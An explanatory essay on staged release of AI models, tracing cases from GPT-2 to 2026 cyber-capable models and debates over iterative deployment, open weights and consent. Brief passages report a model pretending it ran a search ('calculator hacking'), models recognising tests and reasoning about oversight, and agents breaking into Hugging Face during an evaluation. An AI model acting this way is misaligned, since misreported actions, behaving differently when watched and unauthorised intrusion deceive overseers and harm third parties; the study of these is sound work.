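# Staged release of AI models as a way to discover unexpected capabilities and harms

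## What a staged release is and where it has been tried

In a staged release, a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in planned steps, with time between steps to study the model and the option to stop. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Developers have since staged the release of image generators, chatbots and, in 2026, models so good at finding software flaws that their makers limited access to selected security teams. Supporters argue that small-scale real-world use reveals unforeseen capabilities and harms before the model reaches many people.

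Each stage of a release is defined by who has access, to which version of the model, and with which safeguards. Many models now begin with internal use, when only the developer's staff can run them. A limited preview may follow, open to invited, approved or waitlisted users. In a wide release, anyone, or any paying customer, can use the model.

What a developer can do after discovering a harm depends on how people access the model. Under hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw it, or return users to an earlier version (a rollback). A developer that publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, loses these options because anyone can copy the file and run it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) lists as a separate risk that a developer cannot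 shut down a model after its weights have been published or leaked.

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later put the forms of access in order. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, drew up a scale of six levels from the releases of 2018 to 2022:

- **Fully closed:** outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
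- **Gradual or staged:** access grows over time, as with GPT-2.
- **Hosted:** people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- **API:** other programs can send requests to the model through a software interface, which is how GPT-3 first reached outsiders.
- **Downloadable:** users get the weights, while the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
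- **Fully open:** everything is available, training data included, as with the language model BLOOM.

Towards the open end of the scale, outside research and auditing get easier, but misuse gets harder to control. Staged release fits awkwardly because it describes a process of moving along the scale, while the other five levels describe fixed degrees of access. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today and is listed as "staged" only because of how OpenAI first released it. Developers can separately decide to restrict who gets hosted, API or downloadable access, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works poorly for downloads because researchers can pass files to one another. Stages have no standard length, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

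### What a developer can stage

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists a version with 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI planned to study the small ones and use the results to guide its decisions on the large ones. Meanwhile, four university research groups worked with the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface to the larger versions, or both. Studying a small model will not reveal emergent capabilities, which Gipiškis and colleagues describe as appearing in larger models but missing from smaller ones trained in a similar way. OpenAI also published the weights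 at every stage, so it could not withdraw a version after releasing it, though it could still hold back the next one.

OpenAI kept DALL·E 2, an image generator, on its own servers while the number of users grew. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the research preview began with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then admitted 1,000 people a week, and then became a paid beta that brought in more than a million. OpenAI ended the waitlist in September 2022, about five months after the first preview. Gipiškis and colleagues write that this form of release lets the developer update or shut down every copy with little disruption, and that a flaw that turns up early harms fewer people.

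The cyber tools of 2026 show a newer form of staged release, in which the developer stages functions and safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers, separate AI systems that screened each request and sent those that seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

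OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar system with three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable. A stage like this need not lead to wide release, since a developer may keep the permissive version behind vetting indefinitely.

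In 2022, Stability AI tried a fourth arrangement with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access first and planning to release the weights later. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a version in which the developer first offers the model through an API, to trusted partners or to the public, and looks for dangerous features. It publishes the weights only once it is confident that the risk to society is minimal. According to Solaiman, the Stable Diffusion weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the interval could not be used as planned.

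### Practices that look similar

Pre-release testing covers the evaluations and deliberate attacks (red teaming) that a developer carries out or commissions before users get a model. Testers try to make the model fail in settings chosen for the test, while people in a limited preview mostly use it for their own work. Developers usually do both. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated red teaming and planned to continue human red teaming during the preview.

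In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares them on measures it picked in advance, such as which answers people prefer. The test may reach few people, but it is designed to show which version scores better, and it can miss a harm that none of the measures tracks. It comes closer to a stage of a staged release when the developer also uses the test period to look for problems and is ready to stop the release.

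A release called a "research preview" may or may not be staged. DALL·E 2's research preview started with 200 people. ChatGPT had the same label when it launched in November 2022, but anyone could sign up, so it was a wide release from the first day, though OpenAI hosted it and could keep changing it. Developers also limit access simply because they are short of computing power. Anthropic released Fable 5 to its subscribers "in stages" because it expected heavy demand, not to learn about the model.

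Iterative deployment is harder to separate from staged release. OpenAI uses the term for releasing successive systems and learning from the use of each how to make the next one safe, an idea restated in its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). A staged release opens one model in steps, whereas iterative deployment covers a series of models, any of which may go straight to everyone. OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, disagree about whether GPT-2's release was iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts the two and says the company held GPT-2 back because of an older belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Brundage accused the company of rewriting that history, Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, he thinks the gradual release of GPT-2 already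 followed the iterative philosophy. Brundage has the better case on the definition, since OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it would use findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones.

### Discovery and preparation

A developer may stage a model's release to learn things it doesn't yet know about the model, or to give others time to prepare for what it has already found. OpenAI claimed both purposes for its nine-month staged release of GPT-2. It said the time allowed it to analyze risks and benefits, and gave researchers a chance to work on countermeasures and the public a chance to become warier of what it read.

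Anthropic used its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly for preparation. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had formed the programme because of hacking abilities it had already observed, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were to find and fix flaws in their own software, which Anthropic described as giving defenders "a head start".

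The GPT-5.6 preview of June 2026 involved more discovery. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its new safeguards blocked misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. But it limited the preview because the US government had asked it to, and it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

Giving defenders a head start and discovering unexpected behaviour require different evidence and different users. A head start is judged by how much the defenders repair, and it can succeed even if nobody learns anything new about the model. Discovery means finding a capability, use or harm that the developer had not listed, or had judged unimportant, before the stage began. A head start is best given to the few organisations with the most to protect, while discovery benefits from a variety of users. A group made up only of security teams will probably teach a developer a good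 deal about code but very little about how a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot.

### Why surprises are likely

A tester can check a brake pad against its stated use, but a general model has no fixed list of uses to check. Gipiškis and colleagues define such models by the broad range of distinct tasks they can perform, and they warn that a model may acquire abilities nobody trained it for. Their example is a language model that is highly competent at giving convincing medical advice, although its developer neither intended this nor checked the advice for accuracy. Anthropic discovered a real case because it had thought to test whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. The model outperformed specialised models at this task without having been explicitly trained for it.

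Users also add to what a model can do by trying new prompts, connecting it to other tools, training it further on their own data and letting it run for longer. In April 2026, OpenAI observed that elaborate harnesses, the software people build around a model, were drawing increasingly strong cyber abilities out of existing models by giving them more computing time. Two months later, it conceded that no benchmark threshold can capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. A model's abilities are therefore not fixed on release day, and more patient testing beforehand could not have measured them all.

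### Four questions, and the episodes to put them to

A stage discovers a problem only if the developer had not already listed it and taken it seriously. Otherwise, the stage may have confirmed the problem or shown how common it was. The best evidence of what the developer foresaw is what it wrote before the stage began, because afterwards almost any problem can look as though somebody predicted it.

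Staged release is meant to reveal a model's faults early, so a discovery supports it only if exposure was still small at the time. Exposure is the number of people and sessions the model has reached when somebody notices the problem. Sessions matter because a handful of users can run a model for thousands of hours. A discovery made after millions of conversations is not evidence for staged release, since any product's faults emerge eventually if enough people use it.

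One test of a staged release is whether it changed what the developer did next. What a developer learns from a stage protects people only if someone acts on it, by altering the model, adding a safeguard, postponing the next stage or ordering a rollback. The option to stop is part of the definition of a staged release, but it does little good if the developer never uses it even when the warnings are clear.

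Any judgment of a staged release has to consider the drawbacks of delay, because otherwise the longest delay would always look best. People who could have used the model well go without it. OpenAI made this complaint about its own GPT-5.6 preview, naming cyberdefenders among those kept waiting. The delay may also achieve nothing if another group builds an equivalent model in the meantime. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that if even one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can get around everyone else's precautions.

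The table lists the episodes by date. The 2026 entries include a case of internal use, placed by the date OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built to work alone for long periods, pausing their access and later restoring it. The number of organisations with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The gap in the Fable 5 row was an unplanned suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that US export controls barred foreign nationals from the two models, and that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The GPT-5.6 preview went to about 20 partners, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026), and ended on 9 July, according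 to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

| Date | Model and developer | Staged element | Duration | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Model size | Nine months | Anyone, for each published size; four research partners under separate agreements |
| June 2020–Nov 2021 | GPT-3, OpenAI | Number of users | About 17 months | Developers approved from a waitlist |
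| Apr–Sept 2022 | DALL·E 2, OpenAI | Number of users | About five months | 200 people, then 1,000 more a week, then over a million |
| Aug 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Stability AI | Hosted access before weights | 12 days, until the leak | Users of the hosted model |
| Feb–May 2023 | Bing chat, Microsoft | Number of users | About three months | People admitted from a waitlist |
| Apr 2025 | Update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI | Number of users | A short A/B test, then a rollout within days | A small share of users, then all |
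| From 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Number of users | Two months until its successor | About 50 organisations; about 150 more invited from 2 June |
| From 14 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4-Cyber, then GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI | Functions and safeguards | No end date | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
| From 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic | Functions and safeguards | No end date; Fable 5 offline 12 June–1 July | Anyone for Fable 5; selected partners for Mythos 5 |
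| 26 June–9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6, OpenAI | Number of users | 13 days | About 20 partners |
| Reported 20 July 2026 | Long-running internal model, OpenAI | Internal use | Ongoing in July, after a pause | Some OpenAI staff |

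## The case for staging: use shows what tests miss

Supporters of staged release compare it with the alternative of testing a model in private and then opening it to everyone at once. Different people have defended different parts of the case, but put together it has five premises:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of a general model in advance.
2. Tests before release never match the conditions of real use.
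3. What a developer learns at one stage still holds at the next.
4. A small stage does limited harm, which the developer can reverse.
5. A developer that learns something bad will stop.

The claims about uses and tests explain why a developer needs real users. The other claims explain why it should start with a few and pause before adding more. Researchers can measure how closely tests resemble use and how well one release predicts the next, and a team at OpenAI did both in 2026. Nobody can list every use of a general model, largely because of what a general model is, but researchers can still count how often real surprises turn up. How much harm a small stage can do depends on the model's abilities. Only developers' record can show whether they stop.

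### Uses nobody can list

Few teams can build a foundation model, a large general model that others adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models argued in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that these teams are too few and too alike to think of every good use or every test that might expose a hidden ability. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that outsiders from many disciplines, cultures and language groups must be able to examine the models. GPT-2, which generated English prose, was an early example. Solaiman and colleagues recorded that within months of its release, people had adapted it to complete computer code and answer medical questions.

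New kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself seem to be rarer than new uses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They knew of only one significant new type of misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. But the sample left out business customers, third-party software built on the models, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. Unusual uses are probably more common in those settings than in ordinary chat.

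### Tests that look like tests

According to Williams and colleagues, pre-release tests cover too few situations and use deliberately hard or hostile prompts, so the results reveal little about how often a fault will occur in ordinary conversation. Models can also tell when they are being tested. To measure this, the team asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort records of GPT-5.2 at work, some from real conversations and some from six sets of tests. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every set of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py" gave many tests away. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

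Recognising a test matters little unless the model takes it into account, so another monitor checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it was being overseen. It found them in 62–76% of the tests for scheming and cheating, and in 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts also did poorly at predicting how the frequency of forbidden content would change after a release. When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the prompts had predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance.

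The same team built a better test, which weakens the claim that tests never match use. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. On the comparison where the difficult prompts scored 54%, this method scored 92%. It would also have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But the test needs real conversations, so a developer can run it well only after releasing a similar model. Its predictions can also be far off. For GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live service, some of which they have since fixed.

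### OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment

Replaying old conversations works only if the next model and its users resemble the previous ones. OpenAI makes a similar assumption about AI as a whole in *How we think about safety and alignment*, its 2025 statement of iterative deployment. The company describes two paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person. On the "discontinuous" path, systems leap from toy problems to changing the world. Developers can then learn little about the powerful system from weak ones, and can only practise by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. On the "continuous" path, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and a developer makes the next one safe by studying the current one in use. OpenAI now believes in the continuous path, on which "deployment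 aids rather than opposes safety".

The claim that lessons carry over from one model to the next depends on each model being a small step beyond the last. If it is, most of the new model's faults will already have appeared in some form, and safeguards built for the old model will roughly fit. But if a new ability arrives between two models, use of the earlier one cannot have shown how people would abuse that ability. Millions of people could use a chatbot that is bad at hacking without teaching its developer how to restrain one that is good at it. A long clean record might even make the developer overconfident. Releasing a single model to more users in stages is less vulnerable to this problem, because the model stays the same and the developer needs only early users who resemble later ones.

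OpenAI acknowledges limits to this approach, calling insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, OpenAI might limit the model to trusted users or secure settings, or release tools the model had made without releasing the model itself.

Critics doubt that the steps will stay small. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but thinks that jumps have already happened,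 plausibly including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. His main worry is a future jump in which the same new abilities make safety methods stop working and make their failure far more dangerous.

The measurements favour OpenAI's view when models are closely related. Within the GPT-5 series, the replay method was more accurate than assuming each fault would stay as common as in the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories. Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Using these, they correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, against 1.75 with recent conversations. Lessons from use therefore seem to become less useful as models become less alike, but they keep some value. The team warns against applying its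 results to step changes in what models can do, where a failure would probably do the most harm.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example of the discontinuous view, in which AGI arrives suddenly, and Miles Brundage publicly objected. He wrote that GPT-2's launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of this rested on a belief in sudden AGI. According to Nolan, Brundage also said that many security experts thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time.

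The documents of 2019 mostly support him, though not from the first day. In February OpenAI decided not to release the full model, and it revised that stance in May, as MIT Technology Review (2019) reported. It then let findings on smaller versions guide its decisions on larger ones, and it published lessons along the way. In August, for example, OpenAI said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that other labs had adopted staged release. One document does fit the company's later account. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It had kept to its plan anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process" that might help the makers of future powerful models. MIT Technology Review likewise reported that OpenAI defended the original decision as an experiment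 in handling high-stakes research. The delay had become partly a rehearsal for stronger models, but that does not imply that they will arrive in one leap, because someone who expects steady progress has just as much reason to practise.

The argument over history matters because little went wrong with GPT-2, and the two accounts lead to opposite lessons. If the caution came from a mistaken theory, it looks like an overreaction, and the next person who wants to delay a model will have to prove that it is dangerous. If GPT-2 was an early round of iterative deployment, OpenAI learned something from the delay, because it looked for misuse, found little and went ahead. Waiting between steps would then be part of the doctrine the company still professes. Brundage feared that OpenAI was moving towards the first reading, under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before doing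 anything other than releasing a model. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI changed the disputed passage at some point. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the discontinuous view leads to caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", which makes the caution sound like a mistake. In the later wording, "safety lessons" come from "outsized caution", which is kinder to the people who made the decision but keeps the history that Brundage disputes. Mowshowitz sides with Brundage, arguing that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that the point was to test them while OpenAI could still turn the model off. That overstates OpenAI's control, since it could not recall the weights it had already published.

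### Limited harm and the decision to stop

The claim that small stages are safe depends on harm growing with the number of users. That is a fair assumption for rude replies or bad medical advice, especially under hosted access, where the developer can roll the model back. It is much weaker for a model that could help one user build a weapon or do serious damage by itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers to humanity, objected to OpenAI's doctrine on this ground, Nolan reported. He said gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release stage had begun. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the incident among its reasons for stronger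 safeguards.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). This is evidence that a leading company will give up a launch, but weaker evidence that one would halt a rollout halfway, when customers already depend on the model and could switch to competitors.

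Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer also uses it to learn when to halt. He also suspects that OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons, which currently align with the safety case. If so, that condition is most likely to fail when business and safety favor different decisions. As a partial remedy, Liang and colleagues suggested setting conditions for each expansion beforehand, such as a minimum interval for analysis and a safety standard that the model must pass. A developer would then have to break a stated rule to continue, rather than only persuade itself that it should.

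### Who chooses the early users

The choice of early users largely determines which uses a release stage can reveal beyond those the developer imagined. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 paper by Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors make that choice, for three reasons. Developers who pick their own early users invite charges of favouritism and of manipulating public opinion about the product. Testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. And a board could deliberately recruit people from many disciplines and parts of society, which would reveal more uses, though still not all of them.

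Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2022 that covered only researchers' access. A developer would announce which models were available, and researchers would submit short proposals explaining their purpose, what access they needed and how they would manage risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess each proposal, and the review board would make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision, but anyone could see when it had overruled the board. Liang and colleagues also described a problem the board would not solve. Trusted colleagues are the safest first users, but the general public is the most varied, so the earliest stages are likely to be the least informative.

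The Trump administration did gain a say over early access to GPT-5.6, but its concern was security. It requested a staggered release with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. That may have been a sensible way to limit misuse, but the resulting group of about 20 partners was nearly the opposite of the broad sample the Stanford researchers wanted.

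### Time for society to adapt

Defenders of staging also argue that releasing AI in modest steps lets people adjust their habits, laws and defences before stronger systems arrive. This benefit does not depend on discovering anything. OpenAI claimed it for GPT-2 in 2019, and lists time to adapt among the aims of iterative deployment. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the same case in 2024. In remarks that Willison quotes, she said the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, and that this gave people a feel for what was coming.

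By late 2026 some writers feared that this was ceasing to be true. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes filters, interfaces and legal work, which slow a company racing to build the next one. Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. This would give the developer time to find faults and would alert the public and governments. Patel argues that if a model is too dangerous to release, it is even less fit to design its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, also warns that delay may be very harmful because it leaves a large gap between public and internal models.

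Discovery and adaptation therefore favor different kinds of staged release. A few hundred well-chosen users may be enough to reveal a fault, but a society cannot prepare for a model it has never seen. GPT-2's staged release served both aims, since anyone could download the smaller versions while OpenAI studied the larger ones. A preview for 20 companies gives only those companies time to adapt.

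## The case against: three objections

Some critics think that holding a model back achieves little, because other groups soon build the same thing. Others object that the company is testing its product on people who never agreed to take part. A third group accepts that small trials catch small failures, but thinks the method doesn't work for the worst harms. Critics also disagree about what to do instead. In 2019 some wanted OpenAI to publish all of GPT-2 at once, while others want to keep new models from everyone until outsiders have tested them.

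### Others will build it anyway

Within days of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) that there was no point in withholding the model unless OpenAI had something its rivals lacked. He thought any of dozens of equally strong labs could have made the same advance within a month or two. He agreed that the technology was risky, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

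Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that restricting GPT-2 stopped the wrong people. She told The Verge that most academics could not afford the computing power to rebuild the model, while a determined and well-funded group, such as a government running a propaganda campaign, could do so fairly easily (Vincent, 2019). In a discussion that VentureBeat reported, she said students and researchers with the fewest resources would lose most.

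Delip Rao, an expert on text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted that the danger was real. He told Vincent that propagandists mostly copy and paste from other stories, so the quality of the writing rarely holds them back. Spam filters also check the sender's internet address and recent activity, which better prose can't disguise.

OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce the model. It called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and hoped to limit how many groups reproduced the model at first, giving the field time to discuss the consequences. When a reader pointed this out to Lipton, he replied that addressing a question is not the same as answering it convincingly.

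Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, gave a better reply when he told Vincent that full release would be "irreversible", which is a good reason to wait, even briefly, when the danger is unclear. Lipton was also somewhat wrong about the speed of copying. The copies OpenAI had heard of by August 2019 suggest a head start of months, though not years.

### Photoshop or plutonium

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang of Stanford distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He thought society had to restrict the destructive kind, though secrecy alone would fail because others would repeat the discovery within years, if not months. He argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs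 because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made such editing available in every school, but it did little damage because everyone had heard of it. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to know what GPT-2 could do. He also thought that researchers needed the full model to check OpenAI's results.

Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that text is different from pictures. Pictures usually support a claim that somebody has made in words, and people cannot become suspicious of words in general without giving something up. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of public support, because a model could produce endless short, varied comments on any article. A forum flooded with them might have to end anonymity or shrink to small groups of people who already trust each other. Zelikman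 expected a copy of GPT-2 within months too, but he still supported the delay because it gave lawmakers some chance to respond and let the field practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

Zhang and Zelikman were fairly close in practice. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. Zelikman might have accepted a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would use it. But a fixed date does not suit a release meant for discovery, because the developer has to be able to stop the release if it finds a problem.

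Zhang's distinction also explains why the dispute returned in 2026, since a model that finds and exploits software flaws is much closer to the destructive kind. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, points out in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) that similar alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4 faded. But he admits that he finds the threat to computer networks far more tangible than those earlier fears.

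### The argument over open weights in 2026

Lambert bases his case for open weights on the delay before a closed lab's capability appears in an open model, which he estimates at six to 18 months. He calls this gap a blessing because it leaves time to watch the most advanced systems while an open community still thrives. He also estimates that a model of Mythos's size would need roughly 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run a public copy than could download it. He offers these figures as rough guesses.

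The gap has probably narrowed since then. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in October by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In August, four months after the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic argued that this model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. This suggests that restricting one model no longer controls the abilities for long, though it does not show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos. Uren (2026) had already drawn that conclusion in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that they no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities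 from malicious users.

Outside study also has powerful supporters. In July 2026, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. The signatories wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that open ones let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they have an interest in the outcome too.

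Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He agreed that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good and said that Anthropic had never sought to ban them. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing a defence would take years even in the best case.

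Much depends on whether access helps attackers or defenders more. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers had borrowed their belief in openness from computer security. There, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because someone can fix it. They concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI. Pérez-Cruz warns in *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, that even in cybersecurity the costs "may favour attackers". He expects the medium-term effect to depend on who has the best tools, who can afford to run them, and what incentives they face.

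Copying a model weakens the developer's head start more than it weakens discovery. Most of what OpenAI learned from GPT-2's early users would also have been true of a close copy. But once copies are public, the developer can no longer limit the harm it discovers, because rolling back its own model leaves the copies running. Secrecy hinders discovery more directly, because a partner programme keeps out most of the people who might notice something odd. In 2019 Lawfare, a site on law and national security, credited OpenAI with reducing that problem by sharing GPT-2 with trusted partners, so that large institutions did not gain the whole advantage.

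### Danger as publicity

In 2019 many researchers also suspected that OpenAI had raised the alarm to attract attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, reported the same complaint among academics who study language. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2019), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI had explained the model's limits to journalists, and that people should separate what the company said from how others interpreted it. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between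 the risks of GPT-2 and those of later systems.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks the same people have repeated a trick for seven years, which he sums up in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026) as "Scare, hype, release". Several of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. Its valuation jumped, and two months later it added some guardrails and began selling a model of the same class to anyone.

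Marcus is right about the incentive, but a company can profit from a true warning. The evidence was much better in 2026 than in 2019. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those tests measure whether a model can build a working attack, so they are weaker evidence of how well it finds flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) also concluded that real evidence supported the warning this time, citing the thousands of vulnerabilities Mythos had found. The June release does not prove that the April warning was false, since the public version sent many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

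### An experiment without consent

Marcus complained that Microsoft had been warned about Bing chat's behaviour before launching it. He pointed to messages on a Microsoft support forum in which users in India appeared to describe a misbehaving chatbot called Sydney in November 2022, more than two months before the launch in the West. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (2023), could not verify the transcripts that users had posted. Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, and that lessons from those tests had helped to shape the new preview. This reply supports the case for trials, but it doesn't answer Marcus's question of why the public still encountered the behaviour if the company had learned about it. In May 2023 Marcus told a US Senate hearing that somebody should review a system's safety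 before its maker deploys it widely.

The moral objection applies to more than Bing. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that society runs an experiment whenever it adopts a technology whose effects nobody can know in advance. He proposed 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Staged release at its best meets several of them, because the developer increases the scale deliberately, watches for harm and is willing to stop. Other conditions are harder for a private company to meet, such as that the subjects know they are in an experiment, have some influence over it and can leave, and that a body with democratic legitimacy approves it.

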